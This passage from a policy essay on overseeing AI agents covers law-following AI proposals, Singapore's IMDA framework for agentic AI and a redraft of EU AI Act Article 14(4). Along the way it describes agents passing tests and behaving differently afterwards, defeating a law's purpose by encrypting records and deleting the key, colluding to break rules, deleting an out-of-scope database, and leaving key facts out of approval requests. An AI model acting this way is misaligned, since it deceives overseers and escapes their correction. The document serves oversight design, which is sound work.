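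People would have to make sure agents met these duties. In the riskiest settings, a developer or user might have to show that an agent follows the law before putting it to work. Other options include damages, fines, cancelling contracts that a henchman obtained by deceit, and chips that only run certified agents. Agents would not have to obey every law perfectly. The authors care much more about preventing murder than jaywalking, and would let an agent take some legal risks.

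They think the case is strongest in government. Their example is an American prison where a warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops his medicine. His eyesight is permanently damaged, and he can sue her. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a person, the state may be immune, and the staff who withheld the medicine were deceived. A human warden also has to worry about going to jail. Since the agent doesn't, they want respect for the law built into it.

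The agent would also have to work out what the law is. It could rely on its own reading, but that reading might be eccentric. It could instead predict what a court would decide, although some rules that bind governments never reach a court. An agent that predicted court decisions would also need limits on what it could take into account, so that it did not conclude, for example, that an act is legal because the judge is easy to bribe.

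Many offences require a mental state, so they raise the difficulty prosecutors already face with agents. The authors suggest inferring an agent's knowledge and aims from its instructions, its chain of thought or its internal activity. They also suggest dropping the mental state from offences written for agents. An agent could then comply with a law against deceptive selling by never making false statements to obtain someone's property, and nobody would need to decide whether it meant to deceive.

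The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* takes the opposite view, that courts should treat AI as a tool and apply ordinary product liability. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), some of the scholars who discussed the proposal at Cambridge in August 2025 had a related worry, that calling an agent a legal actor could draw attention away from its developers. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that developers would have a new duty to make their agents law-following. That is a good answer in principle, but a developer's lawyer could still tell a jury that the agent broke the law. A statute could prevent this by stating that an agent's breach does not reduce anyone else's liability.

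Others at the workshop doubted that an agent could have duties but no rights. To decide fairly whether it broke the law, a court might have to let someone defend it and appeal on its behalf. Lawfare accepts this point. The problem seems less pressing if the only consequence is that a company must withdraw or retrain the agent, because the company could present the defence.

Fining an agent that owns nothing would also be pointless. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, suggests Spanish investment funds as a possible model. These funds are not legal persons, but they hold their own assets. People can sue them, and regulators can fine them and must authorise them before they operate. An agent could similarly have a reserved pool of money and need a licence.

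Some participants worried about what would happen if the agents did follow the law. People often resent perfect enforcement, even of laws they support, such as speed limits. If every agent enforced rules that officials have always applied selectively, those rules would affect people far more than legislators expected. Agents might also refuse requests unfairly. For example, an agent that had learned that men commit more violent crime than women could refuse a man's request but grant the same one from a woman.

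Hernandez Delgado thinks the legal side of the proposal is workable but doubts that developers can make agents reliably obey. An agent may behave lawfully during tests and differently afterwards, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". This is the hidden-action problem again, and it is serious because the proposal relies on testing agents before they start work. If an agent learned to pass the test, people would trust it more than they should because it had a licence.

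An agent might also obey the wording of a law but defeat its purpose. If the law forbids deleting tax records, the agent could encrypt them and delete the key. To avoid doing this, it would have to understand what the law is for. Hernandez Delgado argues that interpreting a law's purpose brings back the disputes about values that following the law was meant to prevent. But judges also have to interpret a law's purpose, and people can appeal their decisions. An agent would need a similar check, such as a person who can correct its readings of the law.

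Refusal alone may also achieve little. The agents that declined to attack Hugging Face told no human why, and the attack went on without them. A duty to report would therefore have to name a person to receive the report who has the power to act on it. It should also protect people from false accusations. For example, an agent that suspects fraud could alert the company's compliance officer, who would investigate before anyone called the police.

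### Singapore's checkpoints

Companies already using agents can't wait for these questions to be settled. IMDA, Singapore's media and telecommunications regulator, published guidance for them on 22 January 2026 in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the first framework in the world with a comprehensive guide for businesses that use agents.

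IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously watch everything agents do once there are many of them. It asks companies to choose the points at which an agent must stop and get approval:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare;
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment;
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's job;
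- anything else the user chooses, such as purchases above a certain amount.

The invoice agent's deletion would trigger at least two of these checkpoints, because it is irreversible and the customer database is outside the agent's job. A person would have had to approve it whether or not the agent understood what it was doing, so most of the framework is consistent with leaving oversight rules unchanged. But IMDA warns that an agent may fail to ask for approval that company policy requires, so the company should enforce the checkpoint with software.

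Under the framework, approval requests should also be short and clear, because a tired reviewer will not read pages of raw logs. She can approve or reject a simple action, but it may be better to let her edit a complicated plan. Companies should train reviewers to recognise common failures, such as inconsistent reasoning or reliance on an outdated policy, and regularly audit whether their oversight still works.

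IMDA warns that automation bias becomes a bigger concern as agents become more capable, especially when they have been reliable in the past. That supports giving reviewers fewer and better requests. It also means that a company should not treat a long run of approvals as evidence of careful review. If the agent writes the short requests itself, it could leave out the fact that would have made the reviewer refuse, in order to finish its task. The company could have separate software add the basic facts, such as which database the command will delete and whether a copy exists.

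Automated monitoring supplements the human checks. It can raise an alert when an agent repeatedly fails to use a tool or tries to enter a system without authorisation. Companies can also use agents to monitor other agents, but they should be careful about this after the Hugging Face attack, in which agents helped one another break the rules. They could at least use a different model as the monitor and prevent it from exchanging messages with the agent it monitors.

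IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, from a person who approves every step to one who only audits the agent's work afterwards. It doesn't require a company to prove that an agent understands anything before moving it to a level with less human involvement. The choice depends on the risk, including how easily someone could reverse the agent's actions and how much sensitive data it can reach. This lets a company manage simple agents sensibly without testing whether they understand what they do. But a company that wants to rely on an agent to judge when to ask a person also needs evidence about that judgment.

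According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), IMDA updated the framework on 20 May 2026, after companies commented on it. The new version includes case studies and further practices on automation bias, multi-agent systems, and agents from outside suppliers.

### An illustrative redraft of Article 14(4)

A legislature could draw on all four responses. The table applies them to the five functions in Article 14(4) of the AI Act, with a system that ranks job applicants as the example. The table is an illustration and has no official status.

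| Function | What stays | What is added | Evidence a regulator would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Understanding and monitoring the system | Overseers can understand its capacities and limits and notice anomalies | They also know which harmful actions it can recognise, and can see records it cannot alter | Results when testers change one fact or one permission; comparisons of its reports with the full records |
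| (b) Awareness of automation bias | Overseers remain aware that they may trust the output too much | The employer plants known errors, some of them unflagged, and counts how many the overseers catch | Catch rates for flagged and unflagged errors, measured repeatedly |
| (c) Interpreting the output | Overseers can interpret it correctly | They do not accept the system's account of its reasons without other evidence | How often its explanations omit something that testers know influenced it |
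| (d) Rejecting the output | Overseers can disregard, override or reverse any output | The system refuses to take a step it recognises as unlawful and reports it to a named person | How often it refuses lawful requests or accepts unlawful ones, and whether this varies with who is asking |
| (e) Stopping the system | Overseers can halt it safely | The stop works from outside the system, which must not delay it or work around it | Unannounced stops, including some just before it completes a task |

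All five existing functions stay, because each would still be useful if the system understood its work. The additions mostly require proof that a function works. An employer can comply with the current wording of (b) by telling its staff about automation bias, but the trial in Pakistan suggests that even trained people follow bad advice.

The addition to (d) could create a conflict. Suppose the ranking system refuses to exclude applicants over 50, but the overseer believes the law allows it because the job has a lawful age limit. If she can force the system to continue, its refusal is only a warning, but if she can't, a machine has overruled her. One solution is to let either of them prevent an action. She can always stop the system or reject its ranking, and the system can always decline to produce an unlawful ranking. If she still thinks she is right after a second person has reviewed the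 refusal, she can exclude the applicants herself and be held responsible for the decision.

Reports under (d) should go to someone other than the manager who gave the order. The regulator would also want to know how the employer handled them, since people will soon stop reading reports from a system that sends 400 a week, nearly all of them mistaken.

The redraft could also let an employer reduce human review, but only for the kind of action on which the system has been tested. A provider might show that the system flags 80% of discriminatory rankings. The regulator should then ask how many of the other 20% the system hides, and have independent investigators examine a random sample of unflagged rankings. If they find few problems, the employer could stop reviewing every ranking and keep the random checks. This permission should lapse when the provider updates the model.

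A system that understands nothing could meet most of these requirements. A simple program can block the use of an applicant's age, for example. The regulator would need evidence of understanding only when a provider wants to rely on that understanding, for instance by claiming that its system can recognise a kind of discrimination that no rule covers.
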